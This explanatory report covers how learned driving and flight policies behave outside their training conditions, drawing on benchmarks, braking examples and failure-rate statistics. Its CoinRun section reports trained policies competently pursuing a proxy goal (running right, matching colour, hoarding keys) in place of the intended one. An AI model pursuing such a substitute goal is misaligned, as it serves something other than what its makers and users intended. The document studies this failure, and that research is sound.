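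The output of a tanh or sigmoid unit instead approaches a fixed value as its input grows, so the output of a network built from them eventually becomes flat. *A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering* (2025) trained three small networks, identical except for the type of unit, to predict how far the ground sinks under a load. All three matched the first two years of data to within about 2 to 3 mm. By year 10 the ReLU network predicted about 290 mm of settlement, 190 mm too much. Its typical error over years 2 to 10 was 104 mm, compared with 32 mm for the tanh and sigmoid networks. Those two levelled off at the wrong value, but real settlement also slows down, so their errors stayed smaller.

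Networks that process images often behave differently. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as images become less like the training images, the outputs tend to move towards a single answer, roughly the one that would give the lowest average training error if the network had to ignore its input. For a network that minimizes squared error, this is the average of the training answers. For a classifier, it is a set of probabilities that match how often each class appears in the training data.

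"Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably" explains why a network's outputs drift toward a constant as its inputs become less familiar. Familiar images produce signals that align with the next layer's weights and pass through strongly. Unfamiliar images produce signals that align poorly and shrink from layer to layer, until the network's learned constants (its bias terms) dominate the output. The resulting output is close to the best constant answer, meaning the one with the lowest average training error if the network ignored its input. The pattern appeared across eight datasets and three loss functions, in convolutional image networks and a text transformer.

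This tendency has known exceptions. Images designed to fool a digit classifier moved its outputs further from the constant answer. A network that estimates age from faces drifted toward the constant answer, as expected, when researchers blurred the photographs, but speckled noise made it predict higher ages. The researchers suspect the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

Xu and colleagues' finding that networks extrapolate in straight lines is compatible with Kang and colleagues' finding that outputs tend toward a constant, because the two concern different ways of leaving the training data. Doubling a speed moves one input further in a direction that already varies in the training data. Rotating or blurring a photograph arranges its pixel values in a way that the training data doesn't contain, without making them larger.

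Kang and colleagues also built two decision-makers that earned similar rewards on familiar images but behaved differently on unfamiliar ones. Each had to name what was in an image or abstain, earning 1 point for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The first predicted the reward for every option and chose the highest. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any one class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so abstaining, at 0, becomes the best choice as the predictions drift towards the averages. The second predicted the most likely class. Abstaining was never the right answer in its training data, so it kept guessing however noisy the images became. The gap in rewards grew with the noise. Each decision in this experiment was separate, however, whereas a vehicle's choice affects the next image it sees.

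Transformers, which many newer policies use, bring further limits. Their central operation, attention, takes a weighted average over the items in the input history, with weights based on a relevance score for each item. *Why Do Accumulated Transformations Extrapolate?* (2026) examines what happens to these weights as the history grows while all scores stay between −λ and λ. If K nearby items matter and M distant ones don't, the nearby items together receive at most this share of the weight:

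Ke^λ / (Ke^λ + Me^(−λ))

With λ = 2, ten items that matter can receive at most 98 per cent of the attention when there are ten distant items, 35 per cent when there are 1,000 and 5 per cent when there are 10,000. A policy trained on short drives could therefore give too little weight to the last few seconds of a long one. The result does not cover every trained transformer, since the gap between relevant and irrelevant scores may grow with the length of the history.

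*How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) derives an upper bound on the size of a transformer's outputs when its layers rescale their inputs to a standard size, as most do. Such a network can't match a linear function that keeps growing. *SSA* (2025) trained transformers to infer a linear function from examples in their input. They did this well when the test functions were about as steep as those used in training, but the error rose sharply as the functions became steeper, both in full transformers and in versions with only attention layers.

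### Stopping from 30 m/s

A simplified example shows how much the type of continuation can matter. It uses a vehicle faster than the delivery vehicle and a policy with a single task. When an obstacle appears 60 m ahead, the policy reads the speed v and sets a constant deceleration a, which should stop the vehicle in exactly 60 m. At constant deceleration, the vehicle travels v²/(2a) before it stops, so the correct setting is a = v²/120.

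Suppose the training speeds are spread evenly between 0 and 20 m/s (72 km/h), and three networks fit the rule exactly over that range. No test within the range can distinguish them. At 30 m/s the correct deceleration is 900/120 = 7.5 m/s², but the networks extrapolate differently.

| Continuation | Deceleration at 30 m/s | Stopping distance | Speed on reaching the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rule | 7.5 m/s² | 60 m | 0 m/s |
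| Straight line | 6.67 m/s² | 67.5 m | 10 m/s |
| Levelling off | 3.33 m/s² | 135 m | 22.4 m/s |
| Training average | 1.11 m/s² | 405 m | 27.7 m/s |

At 20 m/s, the rule gives 3.33 m/s² and has a slope of 2 × 20/120 = 1/3. Extending it in a straight line to 30 m/s adds 10 × 1/3, giving 6.67 m/s². The network that levels off stays at 3.33 m/s². A network that returns to the average of v²/120 over the training speeds, 1.11 m/s², brakes more gently at 30 m/s than at 20 m/s.

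These are idealized cases. A real ReLU network can only approximate a curve, and its last straight piece may have a different slope. The drift towards an average is gradual, and Kang and colleagues observed it with high-dimensional inputs, so a network that reads only a speed might not show it. The result also depends on the training objective: a network that minimized absolute error would drift towards the median, 0.83 m/s², giving a stopping distance of 540 m.

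A test just outside the range might miss most of the danger. At 21 m/s, the vehicle stops in 60.1 m with the policy that continues in a straight line and in 66.2 m with the one that levels off. The difference grows from about 6 m to 67.5 m by 30 m/s. The straight line is not always the safer continuation. It is the best of the three for braking because the correct answer keeps rising, but it was the worst for the sinking ground because the correct answer levelled off.

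Someone who knows the physics can improve how the network extrapolates by choosing its inputs. If the network receives v² as an input, it only has to learn a straight line. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026), a tanh network trained on one cycle of sin(x) levelled off outside that range. An otherwise identical network that received sin(x) and cos(x) as inputs stayed within 1 per cent of the right answer there, although the two networks had indistinguishable training errors.

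Building the curve into the network is less reliable. The survey *Hadamard product in deep learning* (2025) describes networks that multiply signals and can therefore continue as curves outside the domain. But when Xu and colleagues used units that square their input to learn a quadratic function, two-layer networks extrapolated well and four-layer networks did not, because stacking squares produces higher powers.

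### Each action changes the next observation

Unlike the braking policy, which acts once, a driving policy acts many times a second. If it steers slightly too far to the right, the next camera image shows the road from closer to the kerb. The recordings may contain few such images, because the drivers who made them rarely drove that close to it. The next steering decision is then more likely to be wrong, which can bring the vehicle even closer to the kerb.

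Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, bounded how much worse a policy can perform than the expert it copies over T steps. Each step has a penalty between 0 and 1, and ε is the average probability per step that the policy disagrees with the expert, measured in the situations the expert encounters. They proved that the policy's expected total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

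The T² in the bound comes from the worst case. The chances of a first mistake at each step add up to at most Tε over the run. The theorem assumes nothing about how the policy behaves in situations the expert never enters, so an early mistake could lead to the maximum cost on all T steps, a total of T. Multiplying the two gives T²ε. For a run of 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the bound is 10, out of a maximum possible cost of 100. If the mistakes are spread evenly over the run, the figure is about 5, because later mistakes leave fewer steps on which to incur cost. If the vehicle always recovers from a mistake within five steps, it is about 100 × 0.001 × 5 = 0.5.

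Two policies with the same error rate can therefore perform very differently over a whole drive, depending on how well they recover from errors. For example, one policy might have learned from recordings in which drivers sometimes drifted and steered back, while the other saw only perfect driving. On a dry road neither drifts far, so their records match. On a wet road, a skid pushes both vehicles towards the kerb, and only the first policy has learned how to steer back.

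The bound can't predict wet-road performance from a dry-road error rate. It uses an ε measured along the expert's path, and it assumes that the vehicle still responds to steering and braking as it did during that measurement. Water on the road changes both the situations the policy encounters and the vehicle's response. The bound is also only an upper limit, and many policies stay far below it because their surroundings or their own reactions return them to the expert's path.

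A recurrent policy has a memory, an internal state that it updates after every observation, so it can combine information over time. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained such policies to navigate mazes and play simple video games. Each policy attempted the same maze or level repeatedly and kept its memory between attempts. After a few attempts, the memory settled into a loop that repeated with each attempt. When the researchers disturbed either the policy's position or its memory, the loop soon returned.

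One test ran two nearly identical copies of an episode and recorded the distance δ between them at every step. The average of log(δ_next/δ) is negative if the copies converge and positive if they separate. Over 1,000 steps, this average was mostly negative for trained policies and positive for untrained networks.

Li and colleagues suggest that such loops explain why recurrent policies generalize better than policies without memory. Their measurements don't establish this, because the researchers compared trained recurrent policies with untrained ones, not with trained policies that lack memory. All the tests used new examples of familiar tasks, and the constant restarting created a regular rhythm that a delivery round would not have. The researchers accept that other kinds of task may produce different behaviour.

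A stable memory could also do harm if it preserves habits that no longer suit the road. Li and colleagues showed how strongly memory guides behaviour. When they transferred the navigation-related part of a well-adapted memory into a policy facing a maze, the policy typically settled on the best path in about 50 steps instead of about 250. A memory adapted to dry roads might guide behaviour as strongly on a wet one, with worse results, but they did not test this.

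Some transformers use their input history to adapt without a change to their weights. In *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) trained the language model Llama 3.1 8B to play Frozen Lake, a game in which the player crosses a grid without falling into holes. The model couldn't see the map, so it had to learn from earlier attempts. On 50 new maps, drawn from the same distribution as the training maps, its score improved by about 900 per cent as it gained experience. Rentschler and Roberts also report good performance outside that distribution.

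This kind of adaptation requires experience of the new conditions, including failures. The model did poorly unless the researchers forced it to explore, so they mixed random moves into its first 20 episodes. Falling into a hole in the game ends the episode and the model can try again in the next one, but a delivery vehicle that fails at its first flooded junction cannot start again.

### Competent driving towards the wrong goal

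So far, leaving the domain has made policies less capable, but a policy can also stay fully capable and use its skill for something its makers didn't intend.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for collecting the coin. They trained a policy without memory for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then placed coins at random in new levels.

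The policy still avoided the obstacles and reached the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. In training, "get the coin" and "go right" had led to the same place, so both earned the same reward. Going right is probably easier to learn.

To find out what the policy was aiming for, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The policy reached the wall in 114 cases and each time kept moving to the right, through the wall, whereas a policy that had learned to reach the wall should have stopped there. Training also used a second network, the critic, which estimates how promising each situation is. The critic gave the highest values to positions next to the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. The two networks had learned different substitutes for the coin, so the critic's values would have been a misleading guide to what the policy did.

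Policies trained in other games learned other substitutes for the intended goal. In a maze, the researchers trained a policy to reach a yellow line, then tested it with a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, matching the line's colour rather than its shape. In a third game, a policy had to collect keys to open chests, and it earned points only for the chests. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the policy went out of its way to collect keys it could not use.

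Langosco and colleagues call these failures goal misgeneralization and give a formal test for them. The test compares two explanations of the policy's behaviour, one in which it pursues some reward and one in which it follows a fixed set of responses without a goal. If the score is low but the goal-seeking explanation makes the behaviour more probable, the policy is misgeneralizing its goal. The test correctly separated wrong goals from incompetence on a small grid, but the researchers concede that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger settings.

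The wrong goals appeared consistently across random seeds. A team that trained ten copies of the CoinRun policy and looked for disagreement might find none, because all ten would run to the right. As with underspecification in general, the data did not determine the goal, but the architecture and training method led to the same one each time. To detect the problem, the team would need a test that separates the coin from the end of the level, and someone would first have to suspect that the policy fails to distinguish the two.

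Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the policy's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the experiment, reports that a policy trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could handle coins anywhere in it. *CoinRun* (2023) reports success with a policy that continued learning in the changed levels without reward there. All of these remedies depend on a person or an algorithm detecting that the coin's position can vary.

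The policy that drove through the junction on the flooded track may have had a similar problem. If every junction in its recordings had a painted stop line, it could have learned to stop for the lines rather than for crossing traffic. When standing water hid the paint, the vehicle would cross the junction with accurate steering and steady speed, and nothing about the ride would suggest a malfunction. The engineer could check this by covering the line on a dry track, or by leaving it visible under shallow water. Whether the shortcut also raises the risk on ordinary dry roads is a separate question.

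### Adding rules, planners and feedback

Engineers rarely leave every decision in a vehicle to a learned network. They add fixed rules, conventional planners and controllers that correct errors as they arise. Each does part of what the network would otherwise have to learn, so two vehicles with identical networks can behave differently outside the domain if these additions differ.

A rule fixes the policy's output wherever the rule applies. In the braking example, engineers could require a deceleration of 8 m/s² at any speed above 20 m/s. The vehicle would then stop from 30 m/s in 56 m, regardless of how the network extrapolated. But this deceleration depends on good grip. On a road so slippery that the tyres can provide only 4.9 m/s², the vehicle needs 92 m to stop from the same speed. The rule also requires 8 m/s² at 21 m/s, where less than half of that would be enough, and a following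 driver may not be able to react in time.

A planner adds a different kind of knowledge. It may receive a list of nearby objects from the network, predict where each will go, and search for a safe route. It cannot learn to "go right" instead of finding the coin, because its goal is written in its code. It also doesn't need to have seen a particular arrangement of vehicles before. Xu and colleagues found a related benefit from building the structure of a task into a network. For example, each step in finding the shortest route through a graph adds up distances and keeps the smallest total. If the network's design already includes picking the smallest, the learned parts only need to add. They showed that suitably designed networks could handle larger graphs than those in training.

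The planner still depends on its inputs. It can't avoid a cyclist missing from the list, and if it assumes dry-road braking distances, it will plan to stop too late in the wet. Searching can even make errors worse. If the network wrongly reports one gap in the traffic as empty, a planner that compares a hundred routes is likely to choose the one through that gap because it looks the fastest.

Feedback corrects errors only after they begin, which can be too late. Suppose the braking vehicle measures its speed again after 30 m and calculates the deceleration it needs to stop in the remaining 30 m. With the network that continued in a straight line, it has been braking at 6.67 m/s², so it is now travelling at 22.4 m/s and needs 8.3 m/s². Tyres on dry asphalt with a friction coefficient of 0.9 can provide up to 8.8 m/s², so the vehicle can still stop in time. With the network that levelled off,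 it has been braking at 3.33 m/s² and now needs 11.7 m/s², which is more than those tyres can provide.

Checking more often would catch the second error sooner, but frequent correction also carries risks. On a slippery bend, a steering controller may measure too little turning and keep adding steering angle. When the tyres reach dry asphalt and grip again, the vehicle turns sharply before the controller can undo the correction. A controller tuned for dry roads can cause a swerve that the learned policy alone would not have caused. Measured comparisons of driving and flight policies show that how much these additions help depends on the vehicle and the test.

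## Measured differences between policy architectures

Driving simulators allow direct comparisons because every policy can drive the same road twice, once in a situation familiar from training and once with something changed. In flight experiments, researchers have also compared versions of a controller with one part removed or replaced. In most of these studies, some policies scored alike on familiar tests but clearly differently on unfamiliar ones. It is harder to say whether the architecture caused the difference.

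### One hundred pairs of routes

Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, laid out 100 pairs of short routes, 219 metres long on average, in one town of the simulator CARLA. The first route of each pair contains a standard CARLA situation or no special situation at all. The second keeps the road, the starting point and the traffic, and changes one thing. The changes come from 17 new classes of scenario, which fall into four groups:

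- something the car should ignore, such as roadworks in another lane;
- an unfamiliar obstacle that the car has to steer around;
- an unfamiliar reason to slow down or stop, such as a deer in place of a pedestrian;
- a situation that calls for behaviour rarely shown in training, such as waiting at a completely blocked road.

Each of the seven learned driving models drove every route with three random seeds. The seeds varied the simulation, not the training, so the results for each model come from a single trained copy.

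Each model received a driving score, which measures progress along the route with deductions for infractions, and a success rate, the share of routes it completed cleanly. The table combines the two as a harmonic mean, 2 × DS × SR / (DS + SR), which is closer to the lower figure. On the changed routes, SimLingo's driving score of 71.7 and success rate of 55.0 combine to 62.2.

| Model | Main input | Familiar routes | Changed routes | Relative drop |
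|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 30.3 | 27.5 | 9.1% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 41.2 | 33.9 | 17.6% |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.5 | 48.5 | 7.7% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 72.4 | 61.5 | 15.1% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 80.9 | 62.2 | 23.1% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and laser scanner | 80.8 | 67.5 | 16.5% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Exact object positions | 86.4 | 64.8 | 25.0% |
| PDMLite-F2D (rule-based) | Exact simulator state | 96.3 | 94.6 | 1.7% |

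SimLingo builds on a vision-language model, a network pretrained on images and text. TransFuser++ combines camera images with LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. The two score equally on familiar routes, but their scores differ by 5.3 points on the changed routes. A team that tested only familiar situations would have had no reason to prefer either.

PlanT 2.0 leads the learned models on familiar routes but falls behind TransFuser++ on the changed ones. It has no sensors and gets every object's position directly from the simulator, so its drop in performance must come from how it uses those positions, not from failing to recognise something in an image.

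The drops are more certain than the order of the models. SimLingo's success rate fell from 79.3 to 55.0 per cent, far more than chance would produce over 100 routes. On the changed routes it trailed TransFuser++, which scored 61.1 per cent, by 6.1 points. The standard error of that difference is about 7 points if the 100 routes are treated as independent, and still 4 if all 300 runs are. Both models drove the same routes, so a route-by-route comparison could be more precise, but it can't be made from the published averages. PlanT 2.0 trailed TransFuser++ by only 3.1 points in success rate, so that reversal could easily be chance.

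The order also depends on the mix of scenarios. These are the combined scores of the four strongest learned models on the changed routes:

| Model | Ignore it | Steer around it | Slow down or stop | Rarely shown behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiP-AD | 82.3 | 40.8 | 70.9 | 42.6 |
| SimLingo | 86.8 | 45.9 | 71.1 | 31.2 |
| TransFuser++ | 93.7 | 40.4 | 77.0 | 47.2 |
| PlanT 2.0 | 82.9 | 36.2 | 86.6 | 36.7 |

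SimLingo is the best of the four models at steering around unfamiliar obstacles and the worst at behaviour it was rarely shown. PlanT 2.0 is much better than the others when the right response is to brake. A manufacturer whose vehicles are likely to encounter stray animals would rank these models differently from one whose vehicles are likely to encounter blocked roads.

### Blocked roads and a painted wall

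In one class of scenario, trucks, vans or hay bales block the whole road, and the car must wait 60 seconds until the simulator removes them. PlanT 2.0 lost 69.5 per cent of its score there, even though it received the position of each obstacle. TransFuser++ lost the least, 26.7 per cent, but it still didn't stop reliably. In one run it detected the vehicle across the road but planned to continue at full speed.

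Another class puts a large wall across the road, and in four cases out of five the wall has a photograph of a road printed on it. All four of the strongest learned models fell from about 100 to 0. SimLingo adjusted its path to follow the road in the photograph and reported a vehicle that was part of the photograph. The photograph doesn't explain every failure, because TransFuser++ has a laser scanner, which measures the distance to a wall whatever is printed on it, and PlanT 2.0 receives no images.

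Part of both drops is due to a harder task rather than unfamiliarity. The familiar route in each pair has no obstacle, so the model only has to follow the road, while on the changed route it has to stop and wait.

The roadworks scenarios are better matched, because the car has to avoid a construction site on both routes. When the researchers removed the main warning sign, TransFuser++ fell from 33 to 0 and SimLingo from 76 to 56. PlanT 2.0 fell from 100 to 0 when they removed the traffic cones but left the sign. The models had apparently learned to recognise roadworks by different cues, any of which would have worked in training.

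### Why the rule-based planner hardly dropped

PDMLite-F2D lost only 1.7 per cent, but this is not strong evidence for writing rules by hand. Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended an existing planner, PDMLite, specifically to handle the new scenarios, because they needed it to check that each scenario was solvable and to record demonstrations for future training. The people who wrote the planner's rules therefore knew the changed routes, which were new to the learned models. The planner also reads the exact state of the simulator, and no car on a road has such exact information about its surroundings.

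A fair comparison would test the original PDMLite on the new routes, or the extended version on scenarios that someone else created later. The published score shows that a planner with perfect information can handle these scenarios once its programmers have anticipated them.

### One driving policy with and without guards

A cleaner way to study rules is to add them to a finished policy without changing the network. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) does this with TFv6, a newer model from the TransFuser family, on the same 100 pairs of routes. Its five rules cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians and steering at speed. Several of them use the stopping-distance formula in reverse to calculate a maximum speed from the free distance ahead. With 10 m free and braking of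 5 m/s², the maximum is 10 m/s. If the car is going faster, the guard overrides the throttle and applies the brakes. In general, the guard carries out the permitted command closest to the one the policy chose, and it does not intervene when the policy's command already satisfies all five rules.

| | Familiar routes | Changed routes |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate without guards | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| Success rate with guards | 92.3% | 81.3% |
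| Driving score without guards | 90.2 | 79.5 |
| Driving score with guards | 86.7 | 80.0 |

The guards slightly reduced performance on familiar routes and raised success by 10.6 points on the changed ones. Collisions with fixed objects fell from 15.0 to 7.7 per cent of routes, and collisions with pedestrians from 6.3 to 3.0 per cent, but penalties for driving too slowly rose from 72.3 to 92.0 per cent. The driving score hardly changed because it penalises delays as well as collisions. The guards stopped the car at a painted wall because one of their checks brakes for any solid object that the radar finds on the planned path. When the policy planned a route into the oncoming lane, the guards could only stop the car and let it run out of time.

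The network's weights were identical in both conditions, so neither training data nor pretraining can explain the difference. However, the test set-up may have differed slightly, because the scores without guards come from the benchmark's public leaderboard, while Patiño Idarraga and colleagues ran the guarded version themselves. They also wrote the obstacle rule with animals and debris in mind, the kinds of object the benchmark introduced, so the guards may share some of the rule-based planner's advantage.

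### Two experiments with quadrotors

*Improving the Resilience of Quadrotors in Underground Environments* (Ward, Paral and colleagues, 2025) compares controllers for flying a simulated four-rotor drone through caves. One controller, MPPI, draws many random control sequences, simulates where each would take the drone, and averages the sequences, giving more weight to the better ones. FlowMPPI does the same but draws its sequences from a trained network that accounts for the goal and the surrounding rock. A third controller uses optimization to calculate a collision-free path, then follows it.

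The researchers trained or tuned all three in a simple room with one large block and tested them in that room and in one full of pillars. They then repeated the experiment with laser-scanned mine tunnels and a larger cavern. Each success rate comes from 100 flights.

| Controller | Block room | Pillar room (new) | Tunnels | Cavern (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path optimization | 100% | 94% | 93% | 86% |
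| MPPI | 98% | 93% | 90% | 78% |
| FlowMPPI (learned) | 100% | 71% | 88% | 76% |

The comparison between MPPI and FlowMPPI comes closest to isolating the learned part. The two were within two points of each other in both training environments, but FlowMPPI fell 22 points behind in the pillar room. In the cavern it was only two points behind, though both scored 12 points lower than in the tunnels. A team that ran only the pillar-room experiment would have concluded that learning the proposals makes the drone fragile, while one that ran only the cavern experiment would have seen no effect.

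Path optimization kept the highest success rate in both new environments, but its successful flights in the tunnels took 145 seconds on average, compared with 43 for FlowMPPI. Ward and colleagues also built a controller that switches to path optimization when the surroundings look unfamiliar. This controller succeeded in 92 per cent of flights in the pillar room and 84 per cent in the cavern.

The second experiment used a real drone. As a drone lands, its own downwash pushes back from the ground and disturbs its height. Zhang, Suganda and colleagues (2026), in *Neural-ESO*, compared two ways of cancelling this disturbance. A neural network can predict it from the drone's position, speed and controls. An observer, a standard tool of control engineering, can infer it from the gap between the motion that the equations predict and the motion that the sensors measure. Their combined controller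 adds the two:

estimated disturbance = network's prediction + observer's correction

The observer then only has to estimate the network's error. The network was trained on landings over flat ground, and a slope was later placed beside the landing zone to change the airflow. The table gives the average height error and standard deviation over five landings.

| Controller | Flat ground | Near the slope |
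|---|---|---|
| Network only | 2.49 ± 0.15 cm | 3.74 ± 1.88 cm |
| Observer only | 1.84 ± 1.89 cm | 0.66 ± 0.10 cm |
| Both | 0.37 ± 0.12 cm | 1.53 ± 2.07 cm |

The combination of network and observer performed best over flat ground, and near the slope it was better on average than the network alone. The observer alone performed best near the slope, since it has no training that could cause errors there. But five landings is a small sample, and the observer's apparently smaller average error near the slope than over flat ground is more likely due to chance than to the slope.

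The same order was clearer in a fast figure-of-eight flight close to the ground. The average errors were 1.91 cm for the observer, 4.09 cm for the combination and 5.47 cm for the network. A basic controller with neither addition had an average error of 4.08 cm, so adding only the network increased the error. Retraining the network on 30 seconds of this kind of flight reduced the combination's error to 0.89 cm, the lowest of all.

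Zhang and colleagues also varied a limit on how steeply the network's output may change with its input. The landing results above used a limit of 1.0. With a limit of 0.5, the combined controller had an error of 0.71 cm over flat ground and 0.63 cm near the slope. This one training setting determined whether the same architecture was less accurate than the observer near the slope or matched it. An engineer who tuned for accuracy over flat ground would have chosen 1.0.

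### Simple and pretrained driving models

In *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared six driving models in photorealistic reconstructions of real streets. Three of them, UniAD, VAD and LTF, were pretrained, and the researchers trained the other three on a dataset they had generated from scenes in Singapore. They tested all six in Singapore and in 70 scenes from Boston absent from that dataset. The scores combine safety, comfort and progress, with a maximum of 100.

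| Model | Singapore | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD (pretrained) | 19.4 | 22.2 |
| VAD (pretrained) | 31.9 | 29.3 |
| LTF (pretrained) | 46.7 | 41.9 |
| AD-MLP (no camera) | 6.5 | 3.3 |
| BC-Safe (imitates safe driving) | 33.6 | 34.6 |
| Diffusion | 45.1 | 35.1 |

LTF and the diffusion model score nearly the same in Singapore but differ by 7 points in Boston. AD-MLP, the simplest model, lost half its score, but it had completed only 13 per cent of the average route to begin with. BC-Safe lost nothing, so the table doesn't support a general rule that pretrained models generalise better.

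The test conditions also differ between the two groups. The three models trained on the Singapore dataset were tested in Singapore on scenes from which that dataset was drawn, which probably inflates their scores there. The Boston scenes are "unseen" only in the sense that they were not in that dataset. The recordings from both cities come from nuScenes, a popular public collection, so the pretrained models may already have been trained on the Boston scenes.

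Lin and colleagues then added the same two networks to each pretrained model, one that proposes corrections to the planned path and one that estimates how well each proposal will turn out. In Boston the scores rose to 60.9 for UniAD, 61.2 for VAD and 57.0 for LTF. The spread between the three models shrank from 20 points to about 4, and LTF went from first to last. The added networks mattered much more than the differences between the original designs.

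### What else differed

These results show that particular trained systems behave differently outside familiar conditions. Attributing the difference to architecture requires ruling out everything else that differed. On the paired driving routes, SimLingo and TransFuser++ also differ in their sensors, pretraining and training histories. Gerstenecker and colleagues suggest, from SimLingo's large drop, that pretraining on images and text does not by itself help a model generalize. That may be right, but SimLingo's lack of a laser scanner could also explain the drop.

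Later work on SimLingo shows how much training can matter. *RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) let the model drive in simulation, recorded where it got into trouble, and had an expert program demonstrate what to do there. It then trained the model further on about 51,000 of these samples mixed with the original data. The model's combined score stayed level on familiar routes (80.9 before, 80.1 after) and rose from 62.2 to 70.1 on the changed routes, above TransFuser++'s 67.5. The model also began to stop at blocked roads, although its training routes did not include that scenario.

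The gain of 7.9 points is larger than the gap between SimLingo and TransFuser++, so that gap may not reflect their designs. The gain can't be attributed to data alone, because Zhong and colleagues also replaced SimLingo's language model with a newer one. They report that the two models performed comparably in preliminary tests, but they don't say whether those tests included the changed routes.

A controlled comparison of architectures would hold fixed:

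- the sensors and any other inputs;
- the training data, including data used in pretraining;
- the size of the network and the amount of computation;
- the training algorithm and the effort spent on tuning it;
- the test routes and the scoring rule.

Some of these can't be matched exactly. A pretrained language model has already learned from its pretraining data, and a training setting that suits one network may make another perform very poorly.

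*RLBenchNet* (Smirnov and Gu, 2025) compared seven types of network, all trained with the same reinforcement-learning algorithm, PPO, and adjusted to have about the same number of parameters. It used a lower learning rate for one family of networks to keep training stable, so the comparison did not fully isolate the effect of architecture. The ranking changed with the task. A plain network without memory did best at making a simulated two-legged robot walk, but did worse than most at keeping a one-legged robot hopping. In a maze that requires long memory, only three of the seven types learned anything useful. These results come from learning curves, which measure performance on the training task. They show that architecture matters under controlled conditions, but not how it affects behaviour in unfamiliar ones.

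An early study added that test. In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Packer and colleagues compared feedforward policies, which have no memory, with recurrent ones under several training algorithms. They measured success under default conditions, under varied conditions within the training range (interpolation) and under conditions outside it (extrapolation). These are the results for a simulated legged robot, as averages and standard deviations over five runs:

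| Algorithm | Policy | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | Feedforward | 85% ± 20 | 92% ± 9 | 41% ± 8 |
| A2C | Recurrent | 88% ± 12 | 75% ± 13 | 43% ± 8 |
| PPO | Feedforward | 97% ± 4 | 95% ± 3 | 39% ± 15 |
| PPO | Recurrent | 20% ± 17 | 21% ± 26 | 8% ± 5 |

With A2C, memory made no detectable difference outside the training range. With PPO, the recurrent policies did far worse there, but they had hardly learned the task, so their low score is weak evidence about how well they extrapolate. Changing the training method appeared to have a larger effect than adding memory did under A2C. Feedforward policies trained with EPOpt-PPO, a variant that concentrates on the conditions where a policy does worst, reached 53 per cent outside the range, against 39 per cent with ordinary PPO. With five runs each, this gap is only suggestive.

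In the table, the effect of the architecture depended on the training algorithm, so a question such as "do recurrent policies extrapolate better?" may have no general answer. These policies and tasks are small by current standards.

### One trained copy or the whole design

Because of chance in training, even a perfectly matched comparison needs several trained copies of each architecture. To estimate how many, suppose the researchers train m copies of an architecture and test each on n independent routes. If σ is the standard deviation of true success rates between copies, and p the average success rate, the standard error of the architecture's measured average is

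√(σ²/m + p(1 − p)/(mn))

More test routes shrink only the second term. Suppose σ is 8 percentage points, similar to the spread between A2C runs outside the training range in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and p is 60 per cent. The standard error of the difference between two architectures is then:

| Copies of each | Routes per copy | Standard error of the difference |
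|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 13 points |
| 1 | 10,000 | 11 points |
| 5 | 100 | 6 points |
| 20 | 100 | 3 points |

On these assumptions, a team would need about 20 trained copies of each design to be reasonably confident that a 6-point difference, like the one between SimLingo and TransFuser++, is due to the designs. Training a large driving model 20 times is expensive, which helps explain why researchers usually test the released copy.

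If the maker of the delivery vehicle is choosing between two finished policies, it can test both. The architecture matters if the maker is choosing one before training or plans to retrain the policy every few months. The engineer would have to flood the track again to test each retrained policy.

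## What results outside the domain say about failure rates inside it

When the safety team reports the flooded-track results, the project manager can repeat that the claim is about dry roads. Statistically, that is the right starting point, because a test outside the domain adds nothing to an estimate of the failure rate inside it unless some further assumption connects the two.

### Reweighting the test results

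Testers rarely try each condition as often as it occurs in use. They can correct for this by measuring a failure rate for each condition and weighting it by how common the condition is. Dong, Huang and colleagues, in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, build this into their definition of reliability. For a classifier, they estimate the probability that it gets a random input wrong, where the operational profile determines which inputs are likely. If condition i makes up a share pᵢ of operation and the system fails in it at a rate qᵢ, the overall failure rate is

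Q = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + q_m p_m

Here are invented figures for the delivery vehicle:

| Condition | Failure rate in tests | Share of in-domain driving |
|---|---|---|
| Dry straight road | 0.01% | 70% |
| Dry junction | 0.05% | 29% |
| Dry road with loose gravel | 1% | 1% |
| Junction under 2 mm of water | 40% | 0% |

The sum is 0.007 + 0.0145 + 0.01 + 0, or about 0.03 per cent. The sum would be the same whether the vehicle failed in every wet run or in none. Gravel makes up 1 per cent of the driving but contributes almost a third of the total.

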